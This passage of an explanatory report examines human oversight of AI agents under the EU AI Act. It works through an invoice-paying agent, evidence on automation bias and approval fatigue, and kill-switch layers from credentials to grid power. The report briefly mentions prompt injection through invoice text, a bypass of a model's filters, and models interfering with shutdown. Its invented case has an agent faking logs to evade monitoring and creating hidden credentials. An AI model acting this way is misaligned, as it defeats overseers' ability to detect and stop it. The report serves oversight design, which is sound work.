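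Valente's description of the problem is therefore accurate for this design. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a developer whose agent leaves the clerk no chance to prevent a serious mistake has a weak claim to have provided it. If the developer makes the agent queue its payments until four o'clock, the clerk can read the list and cancel any that look wrong. Suppliers often allow thirty days to pay, so the delay does almost no harm.

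The text of Article 14 better supports the first side. The article covers agents, and its requirement that oversight be effective should mean a pause before any act that nobody can undo. But this requirement is not explicit, so developers must work out which acts need a pause and how long it should last, and a court may require less than this reading does.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats human approval of a proposed action as the kind of oversight the Act envisages, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. The invoice agent makes at least four tool requests for each invoice. If the company receives 500 invoices a month, a clerk would have to approve at least 2,000 requests, of which only the 500 transfers move any money. Most people would stop reading the requests within the first week.

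A second weakness concerns the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes the developer specify oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. This may be too pessimistic, since the deployer must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe those measures. But if the only measure they describe is that "a competent employee should monitor payments", the deployer could comply with little monitoring.

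People who accept that Article 14 covers agents still disagree about what evidence a company needs. Sirkkavaara wants companies to record whether each consequential act was permitted, denied or sent to a person. He has developed an open-source tool for this, so he has an interest in the answer. Remy Wehrung replied on the forum that the more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. He noted that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to people for review. He added that nobody outside the company can check its reasons for granting a permission without seeing what the agent did with it. They eventually largely agreed that a company needs both kinds of evidence. The invoice company, for example, should be able to explain why its agent can make payments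 and show which payments it made.

### Guidance outside the EU

Singapore's guidance comes closer to specifying which acts need a person's approval. Under IMDA's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, organisations should assess an agent's risks before deployment and limit them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. They should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users to use it responsibly. They should also make people meaningfully accountable for the agent, including by setting checkpoints where someone must approve its acts, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones. A finance director can quickly turn this into a list of rules. But the framework is voluntary, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

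South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but closer to the EU's approach. It requires people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on the field of use. The category includes hiring and loan screening but not paying a company's suppliers, so the oversight duty probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent there either.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST requested public comments on AI agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, identity management was one of the request's six priority areas. This would matter if a supplier's own agent wrote to the invoice agent, because the company needs to know who is behind a message before it pays.

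### Limits for the invoice agent

A company can set limits on an agent before a law requires them. It should enforce them in the harness or at the bank, because an instruction to the model is much easier to defeat. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a fraudster can hide text in an invoice so that the model mistakes it for a new instruction, but the text cannot change the bank's payment limit.

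The most familiar control is an approval threshold. Suppose the company's 500 monthly invoices come to €500,000. Of these, 400 are for less than €500 and average €200, another 80 are between €500 and €5,000 and average €2,000, and the remaining 20 are larger and average €13,000. If a clerk needs five minutes to check an invoice properly, the options look like this:

| Payments that need approval | Approvals a month | Clerk's time | Share of the money checked |
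|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 41 hours 40 minutes | 100% |
| Over €500 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 84% |
| Over €5,000 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 52% |

The €500 threshold looks like the best choice for this company. It requires about five checks a day and covers most of the money. Checking the small invoices too would take another 33 hours to cover the remaining 16%.

Valente would make a threshold compulsory. He proposes barring agents from performing certain acts alone, even with the user's consent, including irrevocable payments above an amount the user specifies. This is sensible, but a careless company could set the amount at €1 million. He also warns about approval screens that make refusing difficult. A page listing a hundred payments with a single "approve all" button would technically satisfy the threshold.

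A dishonest supplier can also exploit a threshold by keeping each invoice below it. If someone sends 200 false invoices for €450 each, none needs approval and the company could lose €90,000. A daily spending limit contains the loss, but the finance director's existing limit of €20,000 is too high now that larger payments go to the clerk, because the small invoices total only about €4,000 a day. A separate limit of €6,000 a day for payments without approval would leave room for busy days and cap the first day's loss at that amount. Once the agent reaches this limit, genuine suppliers also have to wait, but usually only until the clerk has looked at the queue.

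Narrow permissions can also make theft harder without adding a check to ordinary invoices. Suppose the director's approved list of suppliers also specifies their bank accounts, and the agent cannot edit it. If someone sends a fake invoice in a real supplier's name, the company overpays the real supplier, who can return the money. To receive the money, the fraudster would first have to persuade an employee to change the supplier's bank details, and the employee should telephone the supplier on a number already on file before doing so.

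The mandate should also expire. The agent's permission to pay could end at six each evening and resume at eight the next working morning, so that invoices arriving on Friday night wait until Monday, when the clerk is at her desk. The whole mandate could lapse every three months unless the finance director renews it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests that no agent should run without a documented purpose, a risk classification and an owner. Renewal is a good time to check that all three are still correct, especially the owner, who may have left the company.

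Fixed amounts are a crude measure of risk, since a €300 payment to an unknown firm may deserve more attention than a €3,000 payment to a supplier of ten years. Sirkkavaara suggests giving each act a risk score along with the uncertainty in that score. If the system rates a payment at 0.4 and the true value probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45, the company can apply its normal rule. If the range runs from 0.15 to 0.85, the score is too uncertain to rely on, and the system should send the payment to the clerk.

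All these limits can fail if the agent can create other agents. Valente, answering Daniel Živica's question on the forum, argues that an agent should need explicit human approval each time it creates one. If an agent starts a helper for every document search, that rule would again produce so many requests that approval becomes useless. A less burdensome rule is to give helpers no permission the first agent lacks and to count their spending against the same limit. Otherwise an agent with a daily limit of €6,000 could create five helpers, each with its own €6,000 limit, and the company's exposure would be €36,000 a day.

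## How well people catch and correct a system's errors

An approval threshold protects the finance department only if the clerk spots the false invoice when it reaches her. Oversight laws mostly rest on the assumption that she will. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared that assumption with the research and concluded that it is mostly wrong.

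### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents on the use of algorithms in government, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Some, like the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that an official remain free to depart from the algorithm's output. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the other evidence.

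An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person merely sign off on them, though the *SCHUFA* judgment has since made that harder in the EU. When people do have discretion to override a system, they tend to override the wrong outputs. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. Aids meant to make oversight meaningful did not help much either. In some of the experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors.

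Green argues that people miss errors in large part because they are poorly suited to the job of catching them. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Green also argues that oversight rules cause harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. He adds that if a score can change sentences, the court's own worries about error and bias still apply, and a judge's discretion does little to remove them.

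Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also defines "oversight" as only a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, so his findings do not apply to a finance director who sets an agent's limits in advance. Still, a legislature that treats a person's presence as a safeguard ought to have some evidence that the person helps, and Green found that lawmakers rarely cited any.

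### How often people follow bad advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a loan officer's work. The researchers, from the European Commission's research centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group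 that relying on its AI might lead to discrimination.

The warning made no difference to how often people took the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed it in 55% of cases. Someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with the advice half the time, so this figure does not suggest blind obedience, but it is worrying that people followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

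For plain mistakes, the clearest numbers come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, which the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

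| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The "product" was a simulation, and its 30% error rate makes it a poor guide to how radiologists behave with a tool they use every day.

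Other researchers have found much smaller effects, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. The mammogram experiment is an exception, so expertise does not always prevent automation bias. Still, a loan officer with ten years' experience is probably a better overseer than the worst laboratory figures suggest.

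The effort a correction takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they thought well of AI. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This is meant to prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. If a bank copies this rule, its officers may agree with the score more often without good reason.

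### What people do when an agent asks

A loan officer sees one score per file, whereas someone working with an agent may get dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. Much of the data on how people respond comes from Anthropic, which sells a programming agent called Claude Code and can see how customers use it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners.

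Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The news site The Decoder was more sceptical, writing that the same data show experienced users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting support The Decoder's reading. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. A rise in interruptions is therefore weak evidence that people are catching more errors.

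Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool requests from other companies' agents that run on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where it might be most needed. The figures cover one company's customers, nearly half the requests concerned software engineering, and Claude itself classified them. Anthropic could not see checks made outside this traffic, and the figures do not measure whether the people involved noticed mistakes.

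Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code on a programming task. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline researchers call approval fatigue.

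Anthropic used this result to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check as its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which makes most people more careful. The overlap between the two kinds of review is perhaps more informative than either catch rate. The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check let through. Requiring commands to pass both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, barely above that of the check alone.

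In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026), who had no product to sell, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. In another group, a model let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions every time, and participants approved 46% of them.

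The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excesses they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

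The agent's out-of-scope actions in Yan's study were milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might well have been welcome, as might a $12 insurance policy. But 12 of the 34 people whose approval was required for every action let the agent read private messages it did not need, which is harder to explain away. The study took about eleven minutes and no real money was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than if assignment had been fully random.

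Poor approval requests make fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a programmer asked to approve running a file called "setup.py" cannot tell from the request what the code will do, and could approve the wrong thing even while paying full attention.

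### Ten thousand actions a day

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take 83 hours a day. The company would need more than ten full-time reviewers.

It instead installs a filter that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, holds them back, and sends them to a reviewer. This produces 18 real alarms and 499 false ones, 517 in all, which take about 4.3 hours to review. If the reviewer catches 80% of the real ones, she stops about 14 harmful actions, mistakenly approves three or four, and never sees the two that the filter missed.

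The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Flags a day | Hours of review | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 517 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Filter flags every harmful action | 519 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Filter flags 1% of harmless actions, not 5% | 118 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 517 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Reviewer catches 5%, like the tired ones | 517 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

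The reviewer's catch rate matters most. It has the same weight in the formula as the filter's catch rate, since the number of harmful actions stopped each day is 20 × 0.9 × 0.8. But the 90% used for the filter is close to what Anthropic measured for its own check, while the 80% used for the reviewer is far above what Anthropic's testers achieved. Without knowing its reviewer's catch rate, a company can't tell whether it stops fourteen harmful actions a day or one.

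False alarms are not part of the formula, but they take up most of the reviewer's day. Only one flag in 29 is real, and a reviewer who has just approved 28 harmless actions will be inclined to approve the next. Cutting false alarms should therefore raise her catch rate, but Yan's results are a reason for caution, because participants with the model filter answered 10 requests instead of 18 and did not block more.

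A high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests and suggests that many approve by reflex. By the same calculation, a perfect reviewer of this fleet would approve 499 of 517 flags, or 96.5%.

If the company refused everything the filter flags, it would stop 18 harmful actions instead of 14. The reviewer's approvals can only lower that number, so her contribution is to let the 499 harmless actions through. Her review is worthwhile if those include wage payments and urgent orders, but if most of them can wait or the agents can do them another way, the company would be safer without it.

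### Who takes the blame

A reviewer will eventually approve something disastrous, and her name will be on the approval. The nearest human operator then tends to take the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

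One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred from a misleading reading elsewhere that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and the newspapers blamed human error. The designers who had left out the display and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe received much less attention.

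The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

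When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the software error. People are most likely to blame the nearest person immediately after a widely reported accident, before anyone has examined the design, so a regulator or an employer would do well to finish investigating before deciding whom to punish.

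Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, but the law can work the same way. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that US regulations hold pilots responsible for an aircraft even while software flies it. Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and the department disciplined the detective, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

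At an 80% catch rate, which is better than most of the evidence would predict, the fleet's reviewer approves about 800 harmful actions in a working year of 220 days. Punishing her for one of them seems unfair, because anyone in her job would make similar mistakes. She did not choose the filter, the 30 seconds or the length of the queue, and a penalty will not make her successor much better at the job. The company can change those conditions, so penalizing it has a better chance of preventing the next disaster.

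Overseers should not be immune from blame. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to refuse, but approved every case in the queue without opening any, has done something wrong by any ordinary standard. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

### What might make oversight work

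Green reports that training, the usual answer to poor oversight, reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Changing the order of work looks more promising. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The loan officer, for example, would read the decorator's payment history and note her own view before the 34 appeared on the screen. This is harder to arrange with agents, because there is often nothing to decide until the agent proposes something.

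Overseers need authority, and the AI Act requires deployers to give it to them, but the American judges had plenty and often used it badly. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted better guidance on when to override the system.

Limits on workload address fatigue. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions for overseers, and a company could add a cap on decisions per shift. With a cap of 50 flags, the fleet would need eleven part-time reviewers. That might prevent the drop from 17% to 5% that Anthropic observed, but 17% is already poor. It is also unclear how much a slower pace would help, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure and automation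 bias as inconclusive.

Automated monitors do not tire, and in Anthropic's experiment the check's catch rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But when a monitor refers uncertain cases to a person, that person's weaknesses still affect the result, as Yan's second group showed. A monitor that blocks actions by itself will sometimes be wrong with nobody there to notice. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if such changes are rare, because a person who sees three requests a day has time to review them properly.

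A company can't learn from these measures whether its own reviewers catch errors, so it should test the reviewers together with the system. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests of human oversight. Green goes further for public bodies, proposing that an agency publish evidence that its form of oversight works and obtain public approval before it uses the algorithm. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require such a test, but one seems to be the best evidence that people can oversee a system "effectively".

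The company could run a simple test by copying a few days of the fleet's flags into a test environment, much like the "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends, and planting 50 harmful actions among them. These should be about as rare as in real life, one in 29, because reviewers who see an obvious fraud every few minutes will be unusually alert. The test would therefore need roughly 1,440 flags, or just under three days' work. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, and the company can keep the arrangement. If they catch seven, another training course is unlikely to be enough. The company should then let the filter block what it flags, keep its reviewers for the few actions that nobody can undo, and remove the agents' permission for any action that neither the filter nor the reviewers can reliably check.

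## What a stop control can and cannot switch off

Removing a permission is one of the gentler ways to stop an agent. A clerk might only need to cancel a single task, while a government facing a dangerous system might want to cut power to a data centre where the model runs. The speeds in this table are rough estimates and assume that somebody has already noticed the problem.

| Layer | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | How the step can fail |
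|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The clerk | Seconds | Nothing | The next task has the same fault |
| The agent's credentials | The company, its bank or its cloud provider | Minutes | Any software that shares them | The agent has credentials nobody has listed |
| The company's account with the model's developer | The company or the developer | Minutes | Every agent the company runs on that account | The agent uses another account |
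| A capability, such as making payments | The company, by removing a tool; the developer, by adding a filter | Minutes for a tool, days or weeks for a new filter | Legitimate uses of the capability | Users find a way around the filter |
| The model as its developer serves it | The developer | Minutes to hours | The work of every customer who relies on it | Copies run elsewhere, or the agent switches to another model |
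| The data centre | Its operator | Minutes if the operator is willing, far longer if a court has to order it | Other customers' systems in the building | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| The data centre's network links | Network companies and internet exchanges | Hours or days | Other customers' traffic | One link stays open |
| The data centre's electricity | The utility or grid operator | Hours or days, if the law allows it at all | Possibly supply to the neighbourhood | Backup generators start |

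### Stops inside the company

On the Friday evening when the invoice agent is paying a fraudster, the clerk's quickest move is to cancel the running batch. If more false invoices are waiting in the inbox, she also needs to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use the bank account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that this works even if the model is badly misbehaving, because the harness that carries out the model's requests cannot send money without those credentials.

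An agent needs its own credentials if revoking them is to affect no one else. If it uses the finance director's login, for example, revoking that login also locks out the director. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend listing all agents, giving each an identity separate from the employee who launched it, and limiting its permissions to its task. The company can then revoke those permissions through its cloud platform's controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. Salesforce claims that the stop command works even if the agent tries to evade it.

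A stop control also has to check who is using it, because an agent that obeys any stop command is easy to sabotage. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Both problems are good reasons to put the control in the bank's or cloud provider's systems, where the agent cannot change it.

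Even a good control is slow if people hesitate to use it. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This sensibly makes pausing the default when they are unsure. But in 30 minutes, the invoice agent could pay out €13,500 if it paid one false invoice of €450 a minute. The company's €6,000 daily limit on payments without approval would halt it after 13 payments.

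### Withdrawing a capability or a whole model

A company can remove an agent's payment tool and let it keep matching invoices with orders. This is often better than a full halt, because the useful work continues while the agent can't make payments. Withdrawing one capability is much harder for a developer with millions of customers.

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, after someone demonstrated a way around the filters, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic disputed the reasons but complied. Because it couldn't sort users by nationality, it withdrew both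 versions for everyone.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down after the government demanded it, according to a news report that Perez cites. Anthropic took until 1 July, 19 days after the order, to build a filter against the demonstrated method and restore the model worldwide. A developer can therefore withdraw a whole model quickly, but may need weeks to apply a more precise restriction unless it has prepared one in advance.

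Withdrawing a model may not stop an agent whose harness can switch to another company's model or to a foreign one. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, says the harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, possibly spread across several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

Nguyen's conclusion is too strong for most agents. The invoice agent might well switch models, but to pay anyone it still needs the company's bank credentials, which no other model would supply. His argument applies better to an agent that has many accounts its owner doesn't know about.

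### The data centre and its power supply

Switching off the machines in a single building is easy if the people in charge cooperate. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that doing so "could be trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as a relatively straightforward technical task if the systems run only in data centres.

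Stopping an AI system is much harder if the people in charge do not cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines what US authorities could do if an AI system had escaped its deployer's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power quickly. The paper assesses existing US domestic authority. It does not propose a new power or cover international coordination or controls built into models.

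Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the agent from the network or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility.
6. The utility, grid operator or government disconnects it from the electricity grid.

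The ladder usefully starts with detection, because nobody stops a system they believe is working normally. Detection is still unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs.

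In Colgan and colleagues' example, the developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Revoking credentials also fails, because the agent has created extra ones through the firm's billing relationship and nobody has a complete list. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately capable system on identifiable hardware because they reason that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

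The five identified ways an order to cut the power can fail include difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating an agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more sites can run a dangerous system than could have produced it. These sites are also smaller and less visible.

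Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Quartz (2026) reports that in Virginia, the leading region for US data centres, a transmission line fault in July 2024 caused 60 data centres to switch to backup generators at once. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a newsletter article by Gottlieb, cites the state's environment department as saying that data centres used backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025.

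US officials count on this backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their generators (Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). AI companies are also investing in their own gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, so some data centres will depend less on the grid.

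Cutting the grid connection can also harm the neighbours. In the 2024 incident, 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared at once, and the grid operator and local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. An effective order would also have to cover the generators, and somebody would have to go to the site to switch them off. That requires either the operator's cooperation, which the authorities did not have, or a way to compel it. Colgan and colleagues therefore see the courts as the realistic route and grid disconnection as "at best a weak backstop".

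Cutting the network links has an advantage over cutting the power, because it can isolate an agent while leaving its logs intact for investigators. But the authorities would have to reach every company that provides a link, and Colgan and colleagues find the available legal powers unsuitable, untested or both.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose the clerk halts the invoice agent just after the bank sends €4,200 for the office chairs, but before the agent enters the payment in the ledger. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid, with a matching order and delivery record, and sends another €4,200.

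Engineers can prevent this by designing the steps so that they either all take effect or can all be undone. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack such safeguards. A simpler measure for the invoice agent is to give each invoice a unique payment reference and have the bank reject any second transfer that uses it.

Halting a system can do more damage when people depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to sort incoming X-rays by urgency and the developer withdraws the model at two in the morning, a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind thirty routine images. The hospital can cope if it still has a radiographer on duty who knows how to sort the images by hand, but the patient is in danger if the hospital abolished that post when it bought the system.

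The June withdrawal raised a similar problem by taking Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend computer systems and infrastructure. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security executives who warn that a shutdown could disrupt business processes overnight and that smaller companies are more exposed. They recommend that companies list which processes depend on which models and prepare a fallback for the important ones. Their firms sell security products, but the advice is sound for any company whose supplier might fail.

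*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a plan that specifies what to stop, who may authorise the stop, how connected systems will respond and which functions must continue by other means. For the hospital, identifying those functions is the most urgent part of the plan. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where one AI failure could set off others.

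### A safe state for the invoice agent

Perez notes that laws such as the AI Act rarely make clear what counts as a "safe state". For the invoice agent, it could reasonably mean that no new payment can leave the account, every transfer already sent is either in the ledger or on a list for the clerk to resolve, and unpaid invoices remain available with their due dates. The agent should also stay halted until a named person restarts it. Otherwise, a routine reboot at six on Saturday morning could resume the fraudulent payments.

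The precautions needed to reach this state depend on what exactly the company or its suppliers halt:

| What the company or its suppliers halt | What may remain unfinished | How to make the halt safer |
|---|---|---|
| The current task | A payment without a ledger entry | Finish the entry before stopping |
| All of the agent's credentials | The same, and the agent can no longer make the entry | Revoke access to the bank first and to the ledger a minute later |
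| The model | An invoice that the harness cannot finish processing | Alert the clerk if the model does not respond within a set time |
| The computer that runs the harness | A transfer that the agent requested but did not log | Keep the log on another computer and compare it with the bank statement |

If the clerk only suspects a fault, she may do better to slow the agent down, for example by making every payment wait one working day while she investigates. The same delay would be useless at the hospital, because holding an X-ray for a day would defeat the purpose of sorting it.

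If the trouble began with an update, the company can do a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier version with the previous model, instructions and tool settings. A rollback changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't recover money already sent. It would also fail if the fraudster had altered a supplier's bank details, because the earlier version would read the same altered list. The company therefore needs a separate backup of its supplier records. The developer may also no longer offer the old model.

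A person can also take over. Checking all 500 monthly invoices would take the clerk almost 42 hours, so she should start with those closest to their due dates. That is probably manageable for a halt of two or three days.

A second model from another developer would restore the service faster, and one of the executives quoted by ITPro recommends not depending on a single provider. But a second model can undermine a safety stop. If the harness switches to it automatically whenever the first is unavailable, a developer that withdraws its model because of dangerous behaviour will interrupt the agent for only a few seconds. The company should allow automatic switching after a technical outage but require the finance director's approval to switch after a safety stop. This would work only if developers told customers which of the two had occurred.

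### Copies that the developer cannot recall

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls can stop the model for everyone, but it loses that ability once another organisation has a copy.

A private licence leaves the developer with some influence. The contract could require the customer to halt the model when the developer asks, and the developer could sue if the customer refused. But a contractual right does not give the developer the technical means to shut down the model on the customer's machines, as the case in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* illustrates.

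Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that later discovers a danger can take them down and publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies that people already have. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that authorities would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. The most capable models need far more memory than an ordinary phone or laptop has, so the first places to look would be data centres and companies' own servers.

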